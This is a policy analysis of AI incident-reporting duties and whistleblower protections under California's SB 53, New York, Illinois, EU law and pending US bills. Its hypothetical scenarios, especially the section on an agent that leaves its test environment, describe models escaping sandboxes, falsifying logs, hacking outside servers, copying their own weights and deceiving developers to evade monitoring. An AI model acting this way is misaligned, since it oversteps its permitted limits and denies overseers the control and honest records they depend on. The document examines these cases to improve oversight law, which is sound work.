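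They can't observe how much evidence a bank demanded before it reported, so they infer it from the ratio of reports to recorded crime. They then compare this measure with the ratio of reports to banking activity. This is a weakness in their method, because both ratios include the number of reports and would tend to move together even if bankers' standards had no effect. Their conclusion that false reports increased also relies on national figures for how many reports officials dismissed.

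Gara and colleagues emphasise that the authorities received more good reports, while dalla Pellegrina and colleagues emphasise that a larger share were bad. The averages above suggest that both can be true. Whether the authorities were better off depends on whether they had enough staff to find the good reports.

The Netherlands made a similar change from fixed criteria to judgement. According to Unger and van Waarden (2009), whose work both Italian studies discuss, Dutch banks then filed fewer unnecessary reports, and the quality of reports improved. In the United States the number of reports grew and their quality fell. Gara and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement style, since Dutch supervisors preferred to educate banks while American ones preferred harsh sanctions. That fits Takáts's theory, but the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove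 it.

The Italian inspection result also fits the theory, although the researchers present it as evidence against crying wolf. In the model, more pressure improves reports until the fine becomes too large. Many Italian banks filed only one or two reports a quarter and may have been below that point, where pressure from inspectors would help.

### Fining AI companies that don't report

An AI company that must report dangerous incidents is like a bank in some respects. It sees events that the regulator can't, often doesn't know how serious they are, and could protect itself by reporting everything. It could also have an AI model write the reports, which would lower the cost of filing to near the figure in the last row of the table.

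Takáts argues for moderate fines because banks are "honest informants" about somebody else's crime. An AI company, however, reports on itself, and a report may drive away customers or delay a release. The fine has to outweigh that loss as well as the trouble of filing. It has to be larger still if the regulator is unlikely to discover an unreported incident, as the third row shows. If a company expects to earn billions from a model, it might choose to pay a small fixed penalty instead of reporting, even if the same penalty looks sensible for a bank.

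A better approach is to distinguish between hiding an incident and misjudging one. A company should face a heavy fine if it knew a model had broken out of its test environment and said nothing, but not if it recorded an ambiguous event, investigated it and reasonably decided it was minor. This extends the reasonable belief standard to decisions not to report, and removes most of a company's reason to report everything. This only works if companies keep their records, so destroying them must also carry a heavy fine.

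Regulators could also leave less to judgement by listing events that companies must always report. US banks, for example, must report any cash transaction above $10,000, and an inspector can easily check whether they did. But criminals learned to split large deposits into smaller ones, and an AI company might describe one serious failure as several trivial ones. The United States also required banks to report suspicious activity because fixed rules were not enough.

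More detailed reports would help the regulator tell strong ones from weak ones. In Takáts's model, reports lose their value because the authority can't do this. Companies could rate the seriousness of each incident, but filers tend to exaggerate. Italian banks rated about 65% of their reports as high-risk, while officials gave that rating to 50%. Requiring a short technical account from a named engineer, with the logs attached, would be more useful. It would discourage careless filing, as a fee does, and also give the regulator evidence.

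Over-reporting should be easier to manage in AI than in banking, where thousands of institutions send hundreds of thousands of reports a year. A regulator with a dozen companies to watch can phone one that files too much and tell it what to leave out, much as Dutch supervisors did with their banks. The regulator should keep reports from individuals in a separate queue, so that an engineer's warning doesn't get lost among automated notices from the engineer's employer.

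## Legal protection and reporting channels for staff of AI labs

Congress has protected whistleblowers at private companies industry by industry rather than through one general law. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives railways and food processing as examples. Congress has passed no comparable law for AI, so staff of AI labs depend mainly on state law, especially in California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters.

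Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in any industry who report a breach of the law. The state's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026, also protects some employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. New York and Illinois protect employees in any industry who report some kinds of danger that are legal. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The last column of the table describes the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the US Congress.

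| | California 1102.5 | SB 53 | New York | Illinois | EU Directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees | Employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Employees | Current, former and prospective staff, contractors and their staff, volunteers | Current and former employees and contractors |
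| Subject of the report | Breach of any law or regulation | Catastrophic danger, or breach of SB 53 | Breach of law, or substantial and specific danger to the public | Same as New York, plus danger to employees | Breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws | Breach of federal law, badly handled danger, or security lapse |
| Recipient | Public agency, supervisor, or colleague who can investigate | State attorney general, federal authority, supervisor, or covered colleague who can investigate | Supervisor, then public body | Public agency or supervisor | Company channel, authority, or sometimes the public | Regulator, law enforcement, Congress, supervisor, or colleague who can act |
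| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Good faith | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| Main remedies | Damages, reinstatement, penalty of up to $10,000 | Early court order, legal fees | Reinstatement, back pay, penalty of up to $10,000 | Reinstatement, back pay, $10,000 penalty | Varies by country | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| Knowingly false report | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection, and a penalty | No protection |

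All of these laws protect some honest mistakes. Illinois may be the most generous, because it requires a belief to be sincere but not reasonable. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct, but Illinois is another exception.

New York generally expects employees to try to tell a supervisor before they go to a public body. Exceptions include cases where the danger is imminent or the employee fears that the company will destroy evidence. Telling a supervisor gives the company a chance to fix the problem, but also lets it learn who is about to report it.

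Section 1102.5 applies whether or not disclosure is part of the employee's job, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A Californian lab therefore can't argue that a safety researcher who reported a breach is unprotected because reporting was part of their job.

### The European rules and the AI Office's tool

The Directive requires each member state to set penalties for people who knowingly report or publish false information. Germany, for example, can fine someone up to €20,000 for knowingly making false information public. An honest mistake brings no penalty, because the authorities have to establish that the person knew the information was false.

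Under the American whistleblower laws, the only consequence of lying in a report is losing protection. But a general federal statute makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to knowingly lie to a federal agency about something material. So the practical difference from Europe is smaller than it appears in the table, at least for reports to the federal government.

The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language and use a secure inbox to read updates and answer questions. The EU Whistleblower Directive generally gives an authority seven days to acknowledge a report and three months, or six in some cases, to say what it has done.

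The EU Whistleblower Directive didn't cover breaches of the AI Act for about the first eight months of the AI Office's reporting tool. It does now, but Kodama and Chen say its protections are for employees whose contracts are under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a useful report and still have no claim under the Directive if a Californian employer dismisses them.

### Whom SB 53 protects, and from what

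SB 53 covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A researcher who tests models for dangerous capabilities clearly qualifies, but an engineer who maintains the training computers probably doesn't, even if both see the same alarming log file. The definition excludes contractors and doesn't mention former employees. Gantt, a Harvard law student who has compared SB 53 with the federal bill, notes that it is unclear exactly which employees qualify.

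Other employees can still report a breach of SB 53 under section 1102.5. Neither law protects them if they report a danger that breaks no law.

Even a covered employee who reports a lawful danger needs reasonable cause to believe that it is catastrophic. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

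- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

This threshold depends more on the severity of a possible incident than on the expected harm. A 1% chance of an incident that kills 1,000 people might qualify, if a court considered 1% a material risk, although the expected number of deaths is only ten. An incident certain to kill 40 people and injure nobody else would not qualify, and a model that contributed to thousands of deaths one at a time wouldn't either.

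Gantt gives the example of an employee who warns that a model is encouraging emotional attachment and contributing to psychotic episodes. The Institute for Law & AI describes a model that could guide a terrorist attack with conventional explosives. Its example concerned an earlier draft of SB 53, but the final list doesn't include help with conventional explosives either.

The employee has to judge whether a court would accept their reasons for thinking the danger is catastrophic, but doesn't have to prove that it is. That judgment is hard for people who, in AIWI's survey, often doubted that they could tell whether a risk was serious.

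The list of recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office receives the companies' own incident reports and must also accept reports from the public. A covered employee who tells the office about a danger that breaks no law may have no protection under SB 53, but would be protected if they sent the same report to the attorney general.

### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million, must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and its response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused of wrongdoing.

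The updates are a sensible response to the fear that nobody will act. To send them to an anonymous reporter, a company needs something like a numbered inbox, which would also let its investigators ask the reporter questions. But the company still runs the channel, and Ganz and Koch would rather have the board oversee it, independently of executives and the legal department.

An employee can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects them only if they have reasonable cause for that belief. Someone who sincerely believes there is a danger but lacks reasonable cause could therefore use the channel correctly and have no protection under SB 53 if managers identified them.

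Under SB 53, a covered employee who reports to the attorney general has no right to monthly updates. The attorney general may pass the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. California's public records law doesn't apply to these reports. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an annual summary of the reports, without identifying details.

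SB 53's most valuable remedy may be an early court order. If there is reasonable cause to believe a developer has retaliated, a judge can act before the case ends, for example by ordering the company to reinstate the employee. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten colleagues, and the order stays in force during an appeal. Trevor Murray was still in court 13 years after UBS dismissed him, so an order within weeks could help an engineer more than damages at the end of a case.

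SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million for large developers that break its rules on transparency and incident reporting, but it sets no fine for retaliating against whistleblowers.

### An evaluator who doesn't work for the lab

Suppose an evaluator in San Francisco works for an independent testing organisation. A lab gives the organisation unpaid access to an unreleased model under a written agreement, meaning that the lab doesn't pay the organisation for its work. In 30 of 100 trials, the model gives a novice useful help towards making a biological weapon. The lab reports 4 in 100 because it counts only complete sets of instructions. The evaluator thinks this understates a serious danger.

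SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If the lab's way of counting meets this test, the lab has broken no law. If the evaluator then reports the danger to the government, the testing organisation might dismiss them, or the lab might cut off the organisation's access to its models.

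*California.* SB 53 doesn't protect the evaluator, because it bans retaliation by frontier developers against their own employees, and the evaluator works for a testing organisation that isn't a developer. If the lab employed the evaluator directly, SB 53 would probably apply, because its list of risks includes biological weapons, and one could easily exceed the law's threshold of 50 deaths.

Section 1102.5 does apply to the testing organisation, but it protects an evaluator only if they have reasonable cause to believe that somebody broke the law. An evaluator who didn't know the lab's reasons might reasonably think that the lab's figure was illegally misleading. One who had heard the explanation and understood the exemption would find that harder to argue, and could therefore have less protection for giving the same warning.

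New York and Illinois protect reports of dangers that break no law, but only if the report concerns something the employer is doing. Here the employer is the testing organisation, but the dangerous model belongs to the lab. The evaluator might have a case if the testing organisation had approved the lower figure, but otherwise probably wouldn't.

The EU Directive would protect an evaluator employed in Germany better in one respect. It covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors' staff, and also the organisation they work for. It counts cancelling a contract early as retaliation, so the lab couldn't lawfully punish the evaluator by ending the organisation's contract early.

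But the Directive covers breaches of EU law, not every danger. Those breaches include conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, and the AI Act requires companies to assess the serious risks of their most capable models. So the evaluator might reasonably believe that the understated result was a breach. If they knew it was entirely lawful, the Directive wouldn't protect them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI but not Meta, promise not to retaliate against people who tell the authorities about systemic risks they learned of through work for the company. Kodama and Chen quote the commitment, which applies to "any person" with reasonable grounds for believing the information and doesn't require a breach. It could cover the evaluator if testing the model counts as work for the lab. But the promise probably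 wouldn't let the evaluator sue, so they would depend on the AI Office to enforce it.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would stop a testing organisation from dismissing one of its evaluators for reporting a danger that a lab had failed to deal with. It wouldn't stop the lab from cutting off access, because the bill binds only employers, which it defines as those who pay the whistleblower for work.

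*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a policy analysis of the bill by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), proposes covering anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. It would also ban retaliation by any company that can influence that person's work through a contract, whether or not the company pays them. This would solve the evaluator's problem, but not that of an academic who tests a public model through an ordinary account. Gitau and colleagues warn that a lab can suspend such a researcher under its terms of service after an inconvenient discovery. Labs do need to suspend people who misuse their models, so a wider law would need a way to distinguish retaliation from a response to misuse. It could use the aviation test, under which the company would have to prove that it would have closed the account anyway.

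### Where the federal bills stand

Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with four colleagues from both parties in May 2025. Their main reason, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) from Coons's office, was that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI employees from contacting the government. The Senate sent the bill to its health and labour committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) recorded no further action by June 2026. Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman to support the bill.

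The bill protects reports to any member of Congress, regulators, law enforcement, and managers or colleagues who can act on them. It also covers reports of any security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. The bill allows up to six years for the court case, but it also adopts the aviation law's complaint procedure, which includes a 90-day deadline. An employee who missed that deadline might never reach the court. Many early complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act failed on technical points like this.

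In June 2026, Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues say this version extends protection to contractors, but the original bill already covers them.

On December 8, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that House and Senate negotiators had agreed on. The negotiators worked from the committee's bill and the House-passed version, so an amendment still waiting for a vote in the full Senate would be included only if they had added it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has no section on AI whistleblowers in its titles on procurement and research, but a later title could contain one. It is unconfirmed whether the amendment survived, and employees can rely on it only if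 it did and the bill becomes law.

A House subcommittee proposed a programme for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department. Mondaq's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) says the proposal provides for protected disclosures but is vague about other details. The programme would cover the department's own use of AI, so it would do little for most lab employees.

The Great American AI Act, a much broader bipartisan draft, also has whistleblower protections. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, takes part of that draft and proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Audits look for problems without waiting for a complaint, and they could help a regulator check what whistleblowers tell it.

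Any of these bills that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will take the majority that month, according to *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026). The whistleblower bill has sponsors from both parties, so it could still pass under the new majority.

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

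The AI Whistleblower Protection Act covers breaches of federal law and "any failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Gitau and colleagues want to delete that phrase so that the bill protects anyone who reports such a danger.

They object that no other federal whistleblower law has this condition and that the bill doesn't define an appropriate response. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law for federal employees, and courts have interpreted it for about three decades. Courts would need years to settle what the new condition means. Until then, a company could point to almost any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection.

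Gitau and colleagues also say that the whistleblower would have to establish both the danger and the inadequate response. This overstates the burden, because the bill protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation. An engineer would need reasonable grounds for thinking the company had responded badly, but wouldn't have to prove it.

The condition creates a worse problem for someone who reports early, when a warning is most useful. Suppose a tester discovers a danger and tells a manager the same day. The company hasn't failed to respond, because it hasn't yet had time to. If it dismisses the tester the next day, it could argue that the report was about a danger and not about any failure. A court might reject this argument, since the bill expressly protects reports to managers, but the tester couldn't be sure.

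The sponsors' wording spares companies that have already dealt with a danger, and it might reduce the number of reports about problems that another team has fixed. But the employee's protection doesn't have to depend on the company's response, because the agency that receives a report can consider that response when it decides whether to investigate.

### Equity, visas and going public

The bill would give a wrongly dismissed employee double back pay, but it doesn't mention equity. The median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, including $245,000 to $317,000 in equity. If a court excluded equity, double back pay for one year would be $480,000 to $624,000, roughly the engineer's full pay for that year. The greater risk is to shares built up over several years, which could be worth much more than one year's pay.

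Gitau and colleagues think the bill would probably let employees recover equity they had already earned, but they think the law on unvested grants is unsettled. They cite *Shah v. Skillz*, in which a court decided that stock options are not wages. They propose naming equity in the bill, a small change that would remove a reason for senior employees to stay silent.

They also propose a fine for retaliation of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $500 million, compared with $10,000 under California's general law. The larger fine would get a board's attention, but it might also make a company afraid to dismiss anyone who had filed a report, including someone who did so to keep their job.

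They also want courts to presume, as California does, that any punishment within 90 days of a report was retaliation unless the employer shows otherwise. This could also encourage false reports. In the Hamburg experiment, employees who expected to lose their jobs often made false reports when every report brought protection. Because employers could rebut the presumption, it is less attractive to liars than the blanket protection in that experiment.

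Visas are a more urgent problem. Foreign workers on the common H-1B visa generally have up to 60 days after losing their job to find a new sponsor or leave the United States, but the bill would make them wait 180 days for the Labor Department before they could sue. A worker could win reinstatement after already having had to leave.

Gitau and colleagues would count the withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation. Workers who made a credible case could stay and work for up to two years, and longer if their complaint was still pending. Some workers might file weak complaints to get the extra time, so officials would have to review the evidence before granting it. They could decide fairly quickly if the worker had documents showing what they reported and what the employer did next.

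None of the American laws in the table clearly protects a lab employee who goes straight to a newspaper. The Directive protects an employee who has reported to an authority that didn't take adequate action in time, or who has reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public, retaliation by the authority's contacts, or a cover-up. Gitau and colleagues recommend similar protection for the bill, except for disclosures of classified information. Ganz and Koch took part in that analysis, but in their own guide, published the same month, they advise against protecting public disclosure because such protection would be unprecedented in the United States.

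The guide's position may be easier to get through Congress. But if no agency has the expertise to act on a warning about a model, an employee who has tried every official channel must either stay silent or speak out and lose all protection.

### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to resist a law that protects every disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a rival could hire an engineer and obtain a lab's methods, or even its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), under the guise of whistleblowing. Such leaks would give companies less reason to pay for research. A public warning could also describe a dangerous capability in enough detail for criminals or foreign governments to reproduce it.

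These arguments are strong against protecting an engineer who posts a model's weights online, but much weaker against protecting a confidential report to a regulator, which doesn't need the weights to learn that a test went badly. The institute suggests that Congress create an official channel with experience of handling sensitive information, and perhaps protect only reports sent through it. Limiting protection to one channel would reassure companies, but it would leave employees with no other protected way to report if the people running that channel ignored them.

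Federal trade secret law already gives people immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. The immunity does not cover reporting a danger that the person knows to be lawful. The evaluator in the example could therefore face a trade secret claim from the lab even after reporting only to the government.

The federal bill might not fix this. It cancels contracts that waive a whistleblower's rights, but a company can sue over trade secrets without relying on a contract. The bill also protects only "lawful" acts of reporting, so a lab could argue that an employee who disclosed its secrets without immunity had acted unlawfully. Congress could close the gap by extending the immunity to confidential reports of any danger that the bill covers.

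Non-disclosure agreements need a separate remedy. SB 53 bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. The federal bill would make such terms unenforceable but wouldn't penalize a company for using them, whereas the SEC can under Rule 21F-17. Gitau and colleagues want to add a similar ban.

### The labs' own policies

A lab can promise its staff more than the law requires. OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. In it, OpenAI forbids retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline and tells employees they may go to government agencies. In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy from the same month, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy, with a route to the board if the report concerned the official in charge. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement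 agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

Companies' own whistleblowing policies cover some people and subjects that SB 53 leaves out. An employee may find it hard to enforce a policy that the company wrote and can change, but a promise about whistleblowing has more legal force if a large developer includes it in its published safety framework. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million. Only the attorney general can seek that penalty, and the money wouldn't go to the employee.

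Independent assessments have mostly examined whether companies publish their whistleblowing policies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven leading developers to have published its policy in full. The institute noted that OpenAI did so only after press reports about its restrictive agreements. Companies have since adopted newer policies.

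AIWI runs a campaign, Publish Your Policies, that presses labs to be more open. The EU code requires companies to remind their workers of the whistleblowing policy every year and make it easy to find. A company can make the policy easy to find by posting it on its public website or on an internal page, but outside testers and job applicants might be unable to read an internal page.

Lawyers can check a published policy for gaps, but the policy doesn't show whether employees trust the channel or whether managers answer them. AIWI's survey is some evidence that a written promise isn't enough. Labs could publish how many reports they receive, how long they take to reply and how many concerns they confirm, much as the NRC does for nuclear plants. A lab that receives only a few reports a year might have to combine several years' figures to avoid revealing who filed the reports.

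## Incident-reporting duties and channels open to outsiders

Labs can choose whether to publish how many concerns their staff raise, but several laws require them to report certain incidents to the government. Most of those laws also let the public submit reports, though few require anyone to respond.

### What companies must report

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must report every "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law, lists four kinds:

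- someone gets at, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it, leads to actual harm
- the loss of control of a model causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

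Only the item on deception covers an event that has harmed nobody. If a spy stole the weights of a lab's best model, SB 53 wouldn't require a report unless the theft led to death, injury or a catastrophe. (The law's whistleblower chapter has a slightly wider definition, which includes thefts that only damage property.)

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this definition almost word for word. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes the same four kinds of incident.

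The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice for general-purpose AI sets the reporting deadlines. According to Kodama and Chen, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

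| | California | New York | Illinois | EU | FRONTIER Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Not yet law |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office | New Under Secretary of Commerce |
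| Usual deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for each day |

In the Illinois entries, the recipients and deadline come from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the starting date from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the fine from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). All the American texts also set a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

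When a report is due depends on what starts the clock as well as on the number of days allowed. In California the clock starts when a company discovers a critical safety incident, so a company still debating whether an event qualifies could argue that it hasn't discovered one. In New York the 72 hours begin once the company knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Early reports will contain mistakes, but both states let companies amend them.

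The EU code deals with early mistakes by requiring further reports. The company must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports must analyse the root cause and describe the chain of events and the remedy. California's form requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally, so a company could fill it in correctly without explaining what went wrong.

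The American fines are small for companies of this size. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, while the EU's 3% fine would be $1.5 billion. California and New York fine only large developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model has the same duty to report incidents but faces no fine under either law for failing to report them.

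Very little of this information will reach the public. Incident reports in both states are exempt from public records requests. California's office may pass them to legislators and the governor, but CalMatters (2025) notes that those copies may omit whatever a company calls a trade secret. California's office must produce an annual summary without names from January 2027, and New York's must do the same from January 2028. If only three or four companies file in a year, a summary that hides their identities may have to be very vague.

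### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a report of any loss of control or theft of model weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. The sponsors' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, also dropped the requirement of harm, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that it left out deception by a model. The FRONTIER Act adds deception back and shortens the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours. It would also fine any frontier developer that failed to report, including the smaller ones that the state laws exempt.

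The same bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A regulator needs a power like this, but it gives companies a reason to hide incidents. Suppose a company expects that reporting an incident would lead to a 45-day suspension and cost it $450 million. If it hides the incident for 180 days, the largest fine is $180 million, and if the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected fine is only $18 million. Aviation addressed this problem by sending reports to a body that couldn't punish anyone. That approach would be a poor fit for an imminent catastrophe, so the government would have to make discovery more likely, through the audits that the bill also requires and a duty to keep logs.

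The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about incident reporting, risk transparency or outside audits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the ban appears to cover existing laws despite the word "new". State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue companies that broke the federal rules.

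The Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its reporting channel, but the section that displaces state law would take effect without delay. For up to six months, California might be unable to enforce its reporting duty while companies had nowhere to send a federal report. Congress could fix this by keeping the state duties in force until the federal channel opens.

### An agent that leaves its test environment

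Suppose a lab is testing an unreleased model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. The lab has tried to cut the test environment off from the internet, but one connection is still open. The agent finds it and spends six hours reading public websites before an engineer notices and stops it. Nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged.

No state law requires the lab to report this, since there was neither harm nor deception. The FRONTIER Act probably would, but it doesn't define "loss of control", and the lab could say that it never lost control because it was able to stop the agent. Small changes to the story change the answers:

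| What the agent does, injuring nobody | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads public websites | No report | Probably | No report |
| Also falsifies a log to hide what it did | Only if the test wasn't designed to provoke this and it shows a materially greater catastrophic risk | Probably | No report |
| Breaks into another company's server without deceiving the lab | No report, unless the damage is catastrophic | Probably | Within 5 days, if the breach is serious |
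| Copies its own weights to an outside server without deceiving the lab | No report | Yes | Within 5 days |

The EU column may also not apply to unreleased models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as quoted by Kodama and Chen, excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market. A lab could therefore argue that an unreleased model falls outside the Act altogether, although the code expects companies to manage risks during development.

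A state might still learn of the escape indirectly. Large developers must send California a summary, usually every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. But the company decides what the assessment covers, and the summary could arrive long after a warning would have helped other labs.

The Governor of California evidently thinks the definition is too narrow. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed in September, told officials to consider adding "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including recent ones at large developers. In November the officials recommended wider incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law.

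The gap is hard to defend given SB 53's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before governments settle on stricter rules. Harmless escapes are some of the best evidence available because they reveal a weakness while there is still time to fix it. A better definition would cover any case in which an agent acts outside the boundary its developer set and reaches a system it had no permission to use. This would still include the six hours of reading, since the lab hadn't permitted any internet use, but not an attempt that the lab's controls blocked.

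The executive order also mentions agents that hacked other companies undetected for months. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery, or at reasonable belief that an incident occurred, doesn't help when nobody notices the incident, and it slightly favours companies that don't look for incidents. Rules on monitoring and record-keeping have to address both problems.

### What outsiders can send, and what they can demand

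The California Office of Emergency Services' web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where members of the public and developers can confidentially report critical safety incidents. New York must create a similar channel, and so must Illinois, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

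Under SB 53, the office "shall" review reports from developers and "may" review those from the public. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act make the same distinction. Outsiders therefore have a right to send information, but no one is required to read it. By comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission answers petitions in writing, though it usually refuses them.

The discretion keeps a small office from being overwhelmed by complaints about rude chatbots. It also means that a careful report from a university laboratory has no more claim to attention than one of those complaints. The office could offer more without reading everything closely, for instance by acknowledging each report and promising a brief decision on any that includes testable evidence.

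Outsiders have somewhat stronger rights in the EU. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, even if they are not a victim. (The AI Office acts as that authority when one company makes both the product and the model inside it.) The authority must take the complaint into account and handle it under a set procedure, but the AI Act does not guarantee a decision or a deadline. Under European data protection law, complainants can take a regulator to court if it leaves them without news for three months, so that law may be the better option for someone whose complaint about a chatbot also involves their personal data.

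Companies that build products on someone else's model have their own right to complain to the AI Office. They must state the facts, the provisions they think the model's maker has broken, and their reasons. These complaints could be unusually good, because a company that sends a model a million requests a day will see failures that no individual user could. But such a company also depends on the maker for access and may hesitate to accuse it.

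The EU's panel of scientific experts can issue a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The alert must give reasons. The Commission doesn't have to act on it, but can respond by demanding documents or testing the model itself. An outside researcher who can't get an answer from a lab might do well to approach the panel, because its members can judge the evidence and their alerts are hard to ignore.

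None of these routes lets an outsider sue a lab for failing to report an incident. In California, only the attorney general can seek the fines, and New York's law expressly states that it creates no private right to sue. Illinois lawmakers added a similar provision, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. People who are harmed can still sue under ordinary law, for example for negligence. In the EU, revised product liability rules that cover software apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. These lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal documents, but they generally require an injury, so they come too late to serve as a warning.

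There is a case for keeping private lawsuits out of incident reporting. If plaintiffs could use every report a lab filed as evidence, the lab's lawyers would draft the reports to reveal as little as possible. A right to an answer from the regulator would do more for safety than private lawsuits, with less risk of making reports uninformative.

### Researchers who find flaws

A lab can't fire an outside researcher who tests its model, but the researcher usually needs an account, which the lab can close. Terms of service commonly forbid attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, even though researchers have to make such attempts to find out whether the safeguards work.

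In early 2024 the artist Reid Southen and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of film stills. Midjourney closed Southen's account during the work, and then two more he opened to finish it. He lost little money, but a researcher whose project depends entirely on one company's model could lose months of work.

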